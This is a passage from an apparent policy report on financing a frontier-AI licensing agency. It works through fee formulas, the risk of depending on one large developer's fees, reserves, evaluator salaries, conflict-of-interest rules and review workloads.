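To show how the formula works, the next table divides a budget of $155 million among six imaginary developers, A to F, with invented revenue shares. In the revenue columns, A earns 40 percent of the group's revenue, B 25 percent, C 15 percent, D 10 percent, E 6 percent and F 4 percent. The columns marked "without A" show the bills if A stopped paying and the agency recovered the whole budget from the other five.

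| $ million a year | Equal fees | Equal fees, without A | Revenue shares | Revenue shares, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.8 | – | 62.0 | – |
| B | 25.8 | 31.0 | 38.8 | 64.6 |
| C | 25.8 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 38.8 |
| D | 25.8 | 31.0 | 15.5 | 25.8 |
| E | 25.8 | 31.0 | 9.3 | 15.5 |
| F | 25.8 | 31.0 | 6.2 | 10.3 |

With equal fees, each developer supplies nearly 17 percent of the agency's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided to its supervisor (at most 15 percent). If one developer leaves, the others' bills rise by a fifth.

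If fees are set by share of revenue, developer A supplies 40 percent of them. If A leaves, every other developer's bill rises by two-thirds, and B pays more than A did. If the agency absorbed the loss instead, it would have to cover $62 million, the full cost of 54 of its 100 evaluators at $1 million each. Losing developer F would raise the other bills by about 4 percent.

A developer could leave the market by merging with a rival, going bankrupt or giving up on frontier models. It could also leave because the agency refused it a licence. This last case is the most worrying, because officials deciding whether to license A would know that about half their colleagues' jobs might depend on the decision.

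Congress could weaken that link by basing the fee on the previous year's revenue and charging every developer above the threshold, whether or not it gets its licence. The agency would then lose no fee income by refusing one model, and refusing a whole company would not reduce its income until the following year.

It could also cap any one developer's share at 25 percent and have taxpayers cover the rest. A's bill would fall from $62 million to $38.8 million, and the appropriation would be $23.3 million, or 15 percent of the budget, about the same proportion as taxpayers pay of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. Moving the excess onto C, D, E and F instead would raise their bills by 43 percent.

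### What a reserve or a longer budget would change

A reserve worth six months of spending would be $77.5 million. If A stopped paying and the other developers' bills stayed the same, the reserve would cover the loss for 15 months. That is long enough to recalculate the fees or ask Congress for help without laying off staff. With equal fees, the same reserve would cover the loss of one developer for three years, because each developer would pay much less than A does under revenue shares.

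Building the reserve over five years would add $15.5 million a year, or 10 percent, to developers' bills. The agency would be poorly protected in the meantime, so Congress might do better to fund the first part itself. The law would also have to let the agency spend the reserve without a new vote. Otherwise the money would be no use in an emergency, like the $6.6 billion in fees that the SEC could not spend.

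The Federation of American Scientists recommends a five-year authorisation and a multi-year appropriation, with a review by the Government Accountability Office after three years. Multi-year funding would let the agency offer engineers secure jobs and order equipment that takes years to build. It would also give industry fewer chances to press Congress for cuts after an unwelcome decision.

But even if the law commits the agency to spending $155 million a year for three years, the agency will still be short of money if a developer stops paying. Fixing developers' bills for those years would make the shortfall worse. If the bills were fixed and A left after the first year, the agency would lose $124 million over the next two, and a full reserve would leave $46.5 million of that uncovered. It seems better to fix the agency's spending for several years but recalculate the bills every year, using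 the reserve to cover any gap in between.

### Hiring evaluators and keeping them available

An agency may not need to pay evaluators $1 million each. If Congress let it pay them $400,000, about twice the ordinary federal maximum, the worked budget would total roughly $90 million. Nobody knows how many good engineers would accept that salary, although the existing testing bodies have hired some for less. Congress could allow the higher pay for evaluators alone, which would be easier to defend than exempting the whole agency from federal pay rules.

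Borrowing staff is cheaper and quicker. IFP mentions temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies bring in people from universities and some non-profits, and loans of staff from other agencies. It regards both as stopgaps. Engineers borrowed from developers would know more about the newest models, but the agency could safely use them only to explain how systems work, not to judge results or see secret tests.

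Thomas also proposes that developers appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the regulator before they could sign off an evaluation. The licence would make them personally accountable, and they could take it to another employer. An officer who could lose their career by signing a false report would have more reason to resist pressure from a manager than Boeing's representatives had. But the developer would still pay the officer's salary, so the agency's own evaluators would need to repeat some of the work.

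Waiting periods before an evaluator can join a developer are harder to design when there are only six developers. Someone who has tested models from all of them would be shut out of most of the best-paid jobs in the field, and might never apply to the agency. The agency could soften this by paying people while they wait. If 15 of its 100 evaluators left each year and each waited six months on an annual salary of $400,000, the payments would cost $3 million, about 3 percent of the $90 million budget.

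In American banking, states whose examiners moved into industry more often were stricter, which is a reason not to make evaluators wait much longer before taking industry jobs. Barring evaluators from assessing any developer with which they are discussing a job would address the most direct conflict of interest and cost almost nothing.

The agency would also have to pay evaluators when there was little to review. Suppose six developers each submit four models a year, and each review takes 2,000 hours. If each evaluator works 1,481 hours a year, the figure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses, the 24 reviews would occupy 32 people. But if the agency has to finish each review within a month, it needs about 16 people per model, or 97 if all six developers submit at once.

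The agency would therefore need nearly all of its 100 evaluators in the busiest month but only a third of them on average. Evaluators could spend the rest of their time building new tests, rechecking models already on sale and investigating incidents, but the agency would have no applicant to bill for most of this work.

A budget of $155 million divided by all the evaluators' working hours comes to about $1,050 an hour, three times the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rate. Billing the 24 reviews at $1,050 an hour would raise $50 million. The other $105 million would have to come from annual fees, a levy or taxpayers. An agency funded only by hourly fees would have to cut its staff to match the average workload, and would then need about three months to finish reviewing six applications that arrived together.
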